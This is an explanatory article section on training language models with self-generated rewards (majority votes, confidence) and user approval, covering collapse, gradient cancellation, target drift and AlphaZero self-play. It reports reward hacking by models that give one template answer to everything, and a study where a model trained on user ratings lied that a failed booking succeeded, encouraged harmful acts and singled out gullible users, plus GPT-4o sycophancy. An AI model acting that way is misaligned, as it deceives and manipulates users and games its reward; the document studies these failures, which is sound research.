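With $\beta=1$, each round leaves a fraction 0.37 of the gap for exact updates, but 0.94 for $\eta=0.1$. After ten rounds, about 0.005% of the gap remains with exact updates and 52% with $\eta=0.1$. The default settings of He and colleagues have no KL penalty, which corresponds to $\beta=0$ and would mean convergence in a single round. But on four mathematics problems that they tracked, the majority answer took 20 steps to reach a share of 80–91% and 50 steps to reach about 99%. The policy ends up where the theorem predicts, but the formula can't be used to estimate how long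 that takes.

The assumption that the majority never changes is harder to justify. He and colleagues reason that a large vote picks the most probable answer and each update makes that answer more probable, so it stays ahead. This reasoning is sound for a single problem in isolation, and the majority never changed on the four test problems. (The paper gives the length of this test as 50 steps in one place and 200 in another.) But those votes used 1,024 samples, whereas the main experiments use eight. In a vote of eight, an answer with probability 0.6 loses outright to a rival with probability 0.4 about 17% of the time and ties with it another 23%. On the four test problems, the initial majority had only 7–15% of the samples, so the result of a vote of eight would be close to random.

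The test also used separate training for each problem, so problems could not influence one another. Such influence is probably the most important way for a majority to change.

He and colleagues ran a larger test on 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward instead of votes. They trained on each problem for 100 passes with eight samples per pass, then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in its original answer. This is good evidence that training mostly amplifies existing preferences, though the three exceptions show that training can also change the answer.

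The theorem covers only majority voting. For the entropy and probability rewards, He and colleagues give a proof sketch, which assumes that each update favours the output with the higher reward. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, which can give a high reward to an output that has a low probability under the model.

### What repeated self-rewarding forgets

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It analyses a loop in which the reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and finds that the starting model's influence decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

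The paper measures the quality of the starting model by

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the model's most likely response. If that response has probability 0.1 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 10. A single round can go badly when $\kappa_0$ is large. With $n$ training samples and $|\Pi|$ possible policies, there are hard cases where the model still gives its top response a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$ or more. After $T$ rounds, however, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives its top response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, this share is no more than

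$$\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad\text{where } S=c^{-1/2}\ \text{ and }\ I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Only $I_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks with every round. The result assumes that:

- the class of possible policies contains the best policy for the regularized objective;
- the model's top response always has a probability of at least $c>0$, on every prompt and in every round;
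- the log-probability of the top response always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma>0$;
- the regularization parameter is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

The bound limits how often the final model has low confidence in its top-ranked response, but that response may be wrong. With the log-probability as the reward, an exact round raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales, which never changes which response ranks first. Suppose the power is 2 and the correct answer starts at 0.40, with one wrong answer at 0.60. The probability of the correct answer falls to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04 over three rounds. If it starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.40, 0.31 and 0.17. Both runs approach zero, so the final outcome depends on which answer started ahead but not on the size of its lead. The result is therefore compatible with the sharpening theorem.

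Even the claim about confidence is weaker than it looks, because more rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The minimum $c$ includes the starting round, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$ and $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is at most $1/\sqrt c$. The term that decays is therefore never larger than the term that stays. A weak starting model still worsens the bound through $c$, which is tiny for long responses. If each token in a 200-token response has probability 0.95, the whole response has probability of about 0.000035, which makes $1/\sqrt c$ about 170.

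### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on its own majority votes. Each step used 16 problems with 32 solutions per problem and a KL weight of 0.001. They tested the model on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on. When the training problems came from MATH, a standard collection, or from past AIME competitions, accuracy roughly doubled, a result comparable to that of training on correct answers.

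When the model trained on the 17,398 DAPO problems, which are harder, test accuracy initially rose about as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400–600 steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved. It then fell sharply, while the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. The collapse also happened on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

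Their explanation is that a model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward without solving any of them.

The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this collapse. If each problem converged to its own initial majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would end up at the initial accuracy of the majority vote, which is usually higher than that of single samples. On hard MATH problems, the base model in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* was right 18.5% of the time with single samples and 50.3% of the time with a majority vote over 64 samples. Pure sharpening on those problems would raise accuracy to about 50% and hold it there. The collapse happens because the theorem's main assumption fails. One template answer can't have been the initial majority on thousands of different problems, so the majority must have changed on most of them.

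He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model. On three competition benchmarks, majority voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers. They then tried to prevent the collapse by varying four settings:

- Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 worked best. Lower temperatures, which make the samples less varied, led to unstable votes, while a higher one delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
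- Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps. One update for the whole batch was the most stable choice.
- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training noisier.
- The number of samples per problem also made a significant difference.

Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. suggest the limit is fundamental. Their tuning results support this for ordinary training on a large dataset, but can't rule out that another method would work.

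The timing of collapse depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a version of the Qwen model with extra training on reasoning examples. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a model for reinforcement learning. They define it as the step at which less than 1% of the vote's rewards match the gold rewards, so computing it requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't.

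### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The strongest evidence in favour of majority voting comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, which examines whole batches instead of single problems. Each training step adds up the contributions of many problems and applies the total to shared weights. When the majority answer is right, a problem makes the same contribution under the vote as under the gold reward, so the two updates can differ only through problems where the majority is wrong. Those differences may partly cancel.

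Suppose a batch has $B$ problems and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the majorities are wrong. Let $R$ be the size of the part of the vote update that is perpendicular to the gold update, relative to the size of the gold update. Then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one problem's error and one problem's gold contribution. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how strongly two errors, or two gold contributions, point the same way on average. An alignment of 0 means they have no direction in common.

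If $\varepsilon=0.5$, $s_e=s_g$, $\rho_g=0.02$ and the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e=0$), $R$ is 0.29 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.05 for a batch of 10,000. The update from the larger batch is almost right even though half the votes are wrong, because unrelated errors add up like the steps of a random walk while the gold contributions reinforce one another. If the errors are as aligned as the gold contributions ($\rho_e=0.02$), $R$ is 0.54 for 256 problems and never falls below 0.5, however large the batch.

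The vote's errors were close to unrelated in the measurements. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold contributions had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.0066 on problems with a wrong one. The vote's errors had average alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

The paper also compares the directions of the updates on five Qwen and Llama models. Even two gold updates differ when they come from different problems, so the comparison has to allow for sampling noise. It splits the problems into halves and computes

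$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ the cosine between the two vote updates. A value of 1 means that the vote and the gold reward push the model in the same direction on average. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, with 1 inside every confidence interval. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

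A wrong vote has so little effect because most of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from the other problems in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution caused less than 1% of that change. In the 4-billion-parameter model's first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems used in the comparison. By a first-order estimate, the update based on the votes still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of those 76.

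The paper corrupts gold rewards for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. One version flips rewards at random, and the other flips the same share by a single rule that marks the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct.

| Share of rewards flipped | $c_\infty$, random flips | $c_\infty$, flips by length |
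|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At a 30% error rate, random errors leave the update's direction intact, but errors that follow the common rule turn it slightly away from the gold update. Confidence rewards favour the same kind of answer on every problem, so their errors have more in common, which also helps explain why they do worse than votes. The cosine for self-certainty was 0.90 on this model, but only 0.76 and 0.79 on two Llama models after controlling for answer length.

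Reward errors, even random ones, do more harm over a whole training run than in a single update. *Checking the Checkers* reports a study that flipped the rewards for a random share of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only about 4 points on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

The cancellation argument explains how the model can learn something that its votes on a single problem don't contain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* followed 66 wrong majorities on hard test problems, and 13 (20%) became correct, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. He and colleagues saw similar transfer in two experiments. In the first, they trained on six problems one at a time. The highest-reward sample for each problem was usually wrong, but the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. In the second, they trained on 32 problems where nearly every initial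 majority was wrong, and accuracy on two competition benchmarks still improved.

Some of this transfer may come just from learning the answer format. Neither the vote nor the gold standard rewards an answer that the program can't find, so both train the model to put its answer in the right place. In the gold run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the share of outputs with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. The paper also notes that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. The agreement it found on Llama models, which were already instruction-tuned, makes a purely Qwen-specific explanation less likely, but the only model trained was a Qwen model.

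Training with gold rewards still ended ahead. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points with vote rewards and 26 with gold rewards. But the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with gold rewards. Vote training mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more often, while gold training also improved the majority answer itself. Doubling the number of problems per batch did not close the gap, so random errors within each batch don't fully explain it.

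### How the errors come to agree

These results are easier to reconcile with collapse given how short the runs were. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained one model for 26 steps. Some other models collapse almost that quickly, as Llama-3.1-8B did, but accuracy in the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues rose for roughly 400–600 steps before it fell. The outcome of a long run depends on whether errors cancel across steps as well as across problems.

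The errors from different steps do not cancel completely. Over nine early steps, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. The accumulated error grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With random signs, the same errors grew as about $T^{0.54}$, so the real errors accumulated slightly faster than chance. The gold updates accumulated as $T^{0.76}$, so at this stage the useful signal was still growing faster than the error.

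That advantage may not last. A problem contributes nothing to the gold update when its samples are all right or all wrong. But the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer on a problem the model never solves, as long as the samples disagree. The main comparison in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* leaves out such problems because they have no gold update to compare with. When the paper includes every problem in a batch of 256, the average direction is still consistent with the gold one, but the perpendicular part of the vote update grows from 43% to 75% of the gold update's size. As the solvable problems run out, these errors should make up a growing share of each step.

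Errors can also become more alike, and a template answer is the extreme case. If a model's answers to a hard problem vary so much that none gets more than two of the 32 votes, an answer carried over from another problem can win with three. Rewarding that answer makes it more common on other problems, because the weights are shared, and it can then win more votes there. Errors that were unrelated converge on the same answer. This mechanism is an inference, since neither study tracked individual answers spreading between problems, but it would explain why the reward and the KL divergence jump so suddenly and why harder problems bring on the collapse earlier.

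*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggests that errors may also accumulate when the model sees the same problems repeatedly. But repetition can't be necessary for collapse, because the model in the DAPO experiment trained on 16 problems per step and had seen at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems when its accuracy peaked.

Batch size may have contributed. The paper estimates that, on three models, the direction shared by the gold contributions outweighs the differences between problems once a batch has about 37 to 66 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step and He and colleagues used 64, compared with 256 in the experiment with near-perfect agreement. Smaller batches add more random error to each step, but random errors from different steps tend to cancel, so small batches seem more likely to hasten a collapse than to cause one alone.

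### What can delay or prevent collapse

One remedy is to change how quickly the labels are updated as the model changes. Stored votes from the base model made training steadier in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, but old labels can also weaken the update. At step 20 of the vote run, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* relabelled the model's outputs with the base model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of problems, nearly as often as the current majority at 35%, yet they gave only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes. Most of the shortfall was in the size of the step rather than its direction, so training on old labels should be slower but still move in roughly the right direction.

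A slowly updated teacher is a compromise between the two. The teacher is a copy of the model that lags behind it and supplies the votes, so a sudden change in the policy doesn't immediately change the labels. It can't correct a wrong initial majority, since in the two-answer example the teacher would vote for the wrong answer in every round. If a template answer keeps becoming more common, the teacher's votes will eventually shift to it too.

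Even frozen votes don't guarantee stability. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, computed the votes once, and made 1,024 updates on those same samples. The vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. The votes never changed, so the cause must have been the repeated training on old samples, the errors in the votes, or both.

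Other methods change which answers count toward the majority vote. Co-Reward, described by He and colleagues, asks the model each question in two wordings and gives an answer one point for each wording whose majority answer it matches. A mistake caused by one wording is less likely to earn both points, but a mistake the model makes under both wordings still gets full reward, as would a template answer.

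Another method, RLCCF, makes a policy's reward depend less on the policy itself by having several models vote. Each model's votes are weighted in proportion to the number of its samples that give its most common answer. Suppose the model from the divisor example gives 10 nine times and 12 four times, while a second model gives 12 twelve times and 10 twice. The score for 12 is $9\times4+12\times12=180$, and the score for 10 is $9\times9+12\times2=105$, so the correct answer, 12, wins. But weighting votes by consistency gives a model more influence as it becomes overconfident. If the first model later gives 10 all sixteen times, its share of the voting weight rises from 43% (9/21) to 57% (16/28), and 10 wins by 280 to 144.

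Training on fewer problems can prevent reward hacking. He et al. trained on random subsets of the DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 held in all three repetitions. The smallest set also changed the model very little, with a KL divergence of 0.057, about half that of the run with 512 problems. Because training on small sets stays stable, self-generated rewards are a reasonable choice for *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the questions it is about to answer.

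Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon gives the same answer in every sample for each problem, after which every advantage is zero and training stops. A large dataset still contains problems on which the model's answers vary, so training keeps pushing it toward a common answer. With a small dataset, however, the gains also stop early.

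Choosing easier problems allows longer training. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of the DAPO problems, judged either by how often the base model was right or by how often its samples agreed. With either measure, the model avoided collapse for three passes through the data and performed about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. Selecting by agreement requires no correct answers, but it also keeps problems on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

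A few gold labels can help detect the collapse, though they don't prevent it. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used the correct answers only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this sample was enough to find a checkpoint close to the best on all of them. Stopping there preserves the gains up to the peak, but further improvement requires a different reward or different problems.

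## Rewards from users' judgement

Users can supply information that a model's own votes lack, because they may learn that a recipe failed or that a repair didn't hold. But their approval can also depend on the model indirectly, because talking to it for weeks or months may change how they judge its answers.

### How a model can raise its approval

Suppose the reward for a response is the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up. At training step $t$, this is

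$$r_t(x,y)=\sum_u w_t(u)\,g\big(x,y;c_t(u)\big),$$

where $w_t(u)$ is the share of the feedback that comes from user $u$, $c_t(u)$ is that user's cognitive state, and $g$ is the probability that someone in that state approves. The model can change what users want or believe, which changes $c$. It can change which users stay and give feedback, which changes $w$. Or it can leave both alone and produce outputs $y$ on which users' existing errors matter more.

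Suppose 100 users ask about their business plans. Fifty of them value candour, and each approves of a candid answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 40% of the time. The other fifty have the opposite preferences, so both answers average 60%. If conversations with the model turn ten of the candour group into people who prefer flattery, the candid answer drops to 56% and the flattering one rises to 64%. If instead twenty of the candour group get annoyed and leave, the averages become 55% and 65%, although nobody has changed their mind. In both cases the target has moved, because the same two answers now get different scores.

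Suppose the model finds an answer that cites an invented market survey, and 90% of users approve because few check. They would have approved just as often on the first day. The model's average reward rises from 60% to 90% while the score of every possible answer stays the same, so the model has exploited the target without changing it. Freezing the users' judgements would prevent the two kinds of drift but not this exploitation.

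### Exploiting errors that users already make

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, gave an early demonstration with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings. In one setting, the user asks for a flight booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error. Simulated users tended to mark the model down for mentioning the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

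In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users reward this behaviour and gave those users recognizable traits, such as gullibility. The model learned to encourage that 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The majority's disapproval didn't prevent this, because a model can respond differently to different prompts and so collect the highest reward from each group.

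The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often didn't reveal a problem. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original.

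Most of this exploits a fixed target, since the language models that played the users never changed. The exception is a setting where users ask whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the model's later responses more highly, so the model could change the target within a conversation. But Williams and colleagues wrote that reaction into the simulation and call the setup unrealistic, so the result isn't evidence that real users would react that way.

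Something similar happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

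It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The flattering answer wins only if approval makes up more than 40% of the total. Two changes that each gave approval-like signals a weight of 25% would pass separate tests, but together they would reverse the ranking. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real weights.)

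OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent it. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results. The episode looks like an exploited target, because OpenAI reports no change in what users wanted, and an existing preference for agreeable answers would explain everything in its account.

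*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) provides independent evidence that users have this preference. Participants held short discussions with one of four versions of an AI. On average, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary version's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version, so training on these ratings would punish objectivity more clearly than it would reward extra flattery. Candid answers can also change what users believe, since the objective version had about five times the odds of lowering a participant's confidence that the ordinary one had.

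### When the best policy changes the user

Carroll and colleagues build their model of changeable users on a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which an action $a$ in a situation $s$ leads to a new situation and a reward. They add the person's cognitive state $c$, which the action can also change:

$$P(s_{t+1},c_{t+1}\mid s_t,c_t,a_t),\qquad R_c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

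The expression on the left gives the probability of each new situation and cognitive state, and the one on the right is the reward according to the person in state $c$. The person in any state can judge any moment, including moments when they were in a different state. For example, a sober person can have opinions about what a bartender should do when that person is drunk.

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. In his original state, he rates being shown it −100 and being left alone +10. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of it +100 and being left alone −100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original state. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

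| Policy | Scored by Bob's judgement at each step | Scored by his original judgement | Scored as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the content | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never show it | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |

A system that maximizes Bob's approval as he gives it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Its reward is −100 in the first step and +100 in each of the other nine. The reward for the same action changes because the system changed Bob, so this is a moved target. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, so the example has no neutral answer.

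We also can't tell from the rewards whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer with exactly the same rewards as the conspiracy system. Diana is tired and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has started exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy system, so the difference must come from something that isn't captured in the rewards.

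In Bob's case, a system that plans only two steps ahead has no incentive to influence him, because influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. A system that plans three steps ahead does, because influencing him then earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a system can permanently change a person's reward function to one that allows a higher average reward in the long run, then influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

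Short horizons, however, hide delayed harms. Clickbait gets an immediate click but gradually destroys users' trust, so only a system that optimizes over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but if flattery makes them want more of it, a longer horizon increases the reward for flattering them.

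### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Choosing more carefully which version of the user scores the system may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in some cases.

| Objective | What it maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each step, by the user's state at that step | Pays the system to make the user easier to please |
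| Final reward | Approval of the whole history, by the user's last state | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Approval by the user's first state | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the states the user would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping users improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if the user develops as they would have without the system | Often allows little except doing nothing |
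| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step alone | Permits clickbait and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Approval by one state that someone has chosen as the right one | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction according to every possible state | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward can lead the system to change the user, even though it seems the safest option because the system gains nothing by making the user's later judgements more favourable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The assistant still receives full reward because it is scored by his original judgement.

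The paper proposes ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". The objective also rules out an acceptable policy if another acceptable policy is better for some version of the user and no worse for the others. It would protect Bob, since his original self objects to the content. But it would also forbid the trainer from ever nudging Diana, because her tired self objects.

These counterexamples don't prove that no good objective exists. A ninth objective might avoid all of them, and an objective that fails in a small invented case could work well in a particular product. But the examples also assume that the designer knows every version of the user's judgement exactly, and real designers would have to estimate them all.

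### Do conversations change users' judgements?

The only empirical condition for the model to apply to chatbots is that conversations change how people judge. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a single conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

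The experiment shows that participants' beliefs changed and that they preferred flattery, but not that the change in beliefs affected their ratings. To show that, participants would have had to rate the same response before and after the conversation. People who have become surer that they are right may well rate the next candid answer lower, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

Longer studies give better evidence of whether users' standards change, because they collect repeated ratings of the same system. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations about personal matters with an AI. The AI kept the same instructions throughout and remembered nothing from earlier sessions. Participants nevertheless felt increasingly understood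 by it, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Because the AI stayed the same, this suggests that the participants' standards changed. The increase was small, though, and no other measure taken after each session rose. Participants also chose new topics each time, so they weren't rating identical outputs.

The clearest evidence for a moved target comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a Llama model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

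In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. The researchers assigned the versions at random and kept them unchanged, so the difference in trends must come from how people responded to them over time.

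This movement would restrain a training loop, because warmth adds less to the reward as people experience more of it. (In Hardt's terms, the echo is negative.) But people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future moved the opposite way. After four weeks, it was about 6 points higher among people who had used the warm versions than among those who had used the cold ones. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. A developer's target would therefore drift toward less warmth if it were based on ratings of how engaging the model is, but might drift toward more if it were based on how much people want to come back.

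### Who stays to give feedback

A model can also move the target by driving away users who dislike it, but there is much less evidence about this. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return but didn't measure whether they did. In the three-week study, about 16% of the people assigned to an AI dropped out, with no significant difference between versions. But participants received payment and a bonus for completing every session, so even those who disliked their AI had a reason to stay.

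A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues indicates how large the effect could be. They had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%. If these people were customers and each moved to the product they preferred, the share of the sycophantic product's users who prefer sycophancy would rise from 54.6% to 100%. Its developer would see almost unanimous approval and might conclude that the public wants sycophancy. Real customers also choose by price, habit and quality, so the actual shift would be smaller.

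### What keeps user feedback anchored

Developers can train with a frozen reward model built from past ratings instead of using users' approval as it comes in. The target can then change only between runs, although the policy can still exploit the reward model's errors. In the conspiracy example, a reward model trained on Bob's original ratings would give the content −100 every time, and the system would learn not to show it to him.

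The target may still change after that run ends, because the next reward model needs new ratings. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist by then, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will reward them. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining can preserve such a change instead of correcting it. Retraining less often would only delay this, as with target networks.

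The gap between runs gives developers a chance to look for drift. They could have users rate a stored set of responses and rate it again months later, and have people who have never used the model do the same. If individual users' ratings change and the non-users' ratings don't, using the model has probably changed users' judgement. If each person's ratings stay the same but the average among active users shifts, the change must come from which users are still active.

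Users also report facts that the model doesn't control. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap will know by the next morning whether it still drips, and flattery can't change that. Such reports are a stable part of a reward that can otherwise change. Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that practical judgements are steadier than feelings. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this comparison did not change significantly over the month, whereas the difference in how engaging they found the two versions did.

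Facts can constrain the model through user feedback only if users learn them before they give it. In the simulated booking conversations, the false confirmation got a thumbs-up because the user rated it immediately. A rating collected at the airport would have been very different. Ratings of advice about personal conflicts are harder to tie to facts, because the advice affects which facts the user ever sees. For example, someone whom the model persuades not to apologize won't find out whether an apology would have worked.

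## Self-play and self-made problems under fixed rules

Go is the most common example of a fixed target. Its rules never change, a program can apply them without error, and programs that trained only against themselves have become far stronger than any human player. But the rules score only finished games. Whether a move leads to a win depends on how the opponent replies, and in self-play the opponent is the model itself.

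Suppose a Go program that plays against itself learns to set a trap in a certain position. At first the move wins 80% of games because the opponent falls for the trap. After another thousand training steps, the opponent no longer falls for it, and the move wins only 30%. The expected reward for the same move in the same position has changed because the model has. By the score-it-twice test, the target for a single move is model-dependent, even though the target for a complete game is fixed.

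### What AlphaZero learns from

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from random play, given only the rules. Its network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program plays both sides of every game. Before each move, it runs a search that simulates many continuations, mostly after moves that have a high probability, lead to positions with a high estimated value, or have had few simulations so far. Each move's share of the simulations gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$.

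Training then reduces the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The squared difference pulls the estimate $v$ toward the result of the game. The logarithm term pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and the last term slightly penalises large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search uses 60% of its simulations on the second move. Training raises that move's probability toward 0.6. The next search starts from the updated network and may favour the third move instead, which would change the target again.

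| What AlphaZero learns from | Fixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a finished game | Yes | The rules always give the same final position the same score. |
| Expected result from an unfinished position | No | The current network guides the rest of the game for both players. |
| Search probabilities | No | The search relies on the current network's move probabilities and value estimates. |

The average reward in self-play doesn't show whether training is working. Let $u(\theta,\varphi)$ be the average result of a player with weights $\theta$ against an opponent with weights $\varphi$, when they take each side equally often. The game is zero-sum, so $u(\theta,\varphi)=-u(\varphi,\theta)$, and a program that plays itself always averages $u(\theta,\theta)=0$. Any update that improves the player improves its opponent equally, so the average stays at zero. Measuring progress requires a different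 opponent. AlphaZero, for example, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion.

### A yardstick set by the rules

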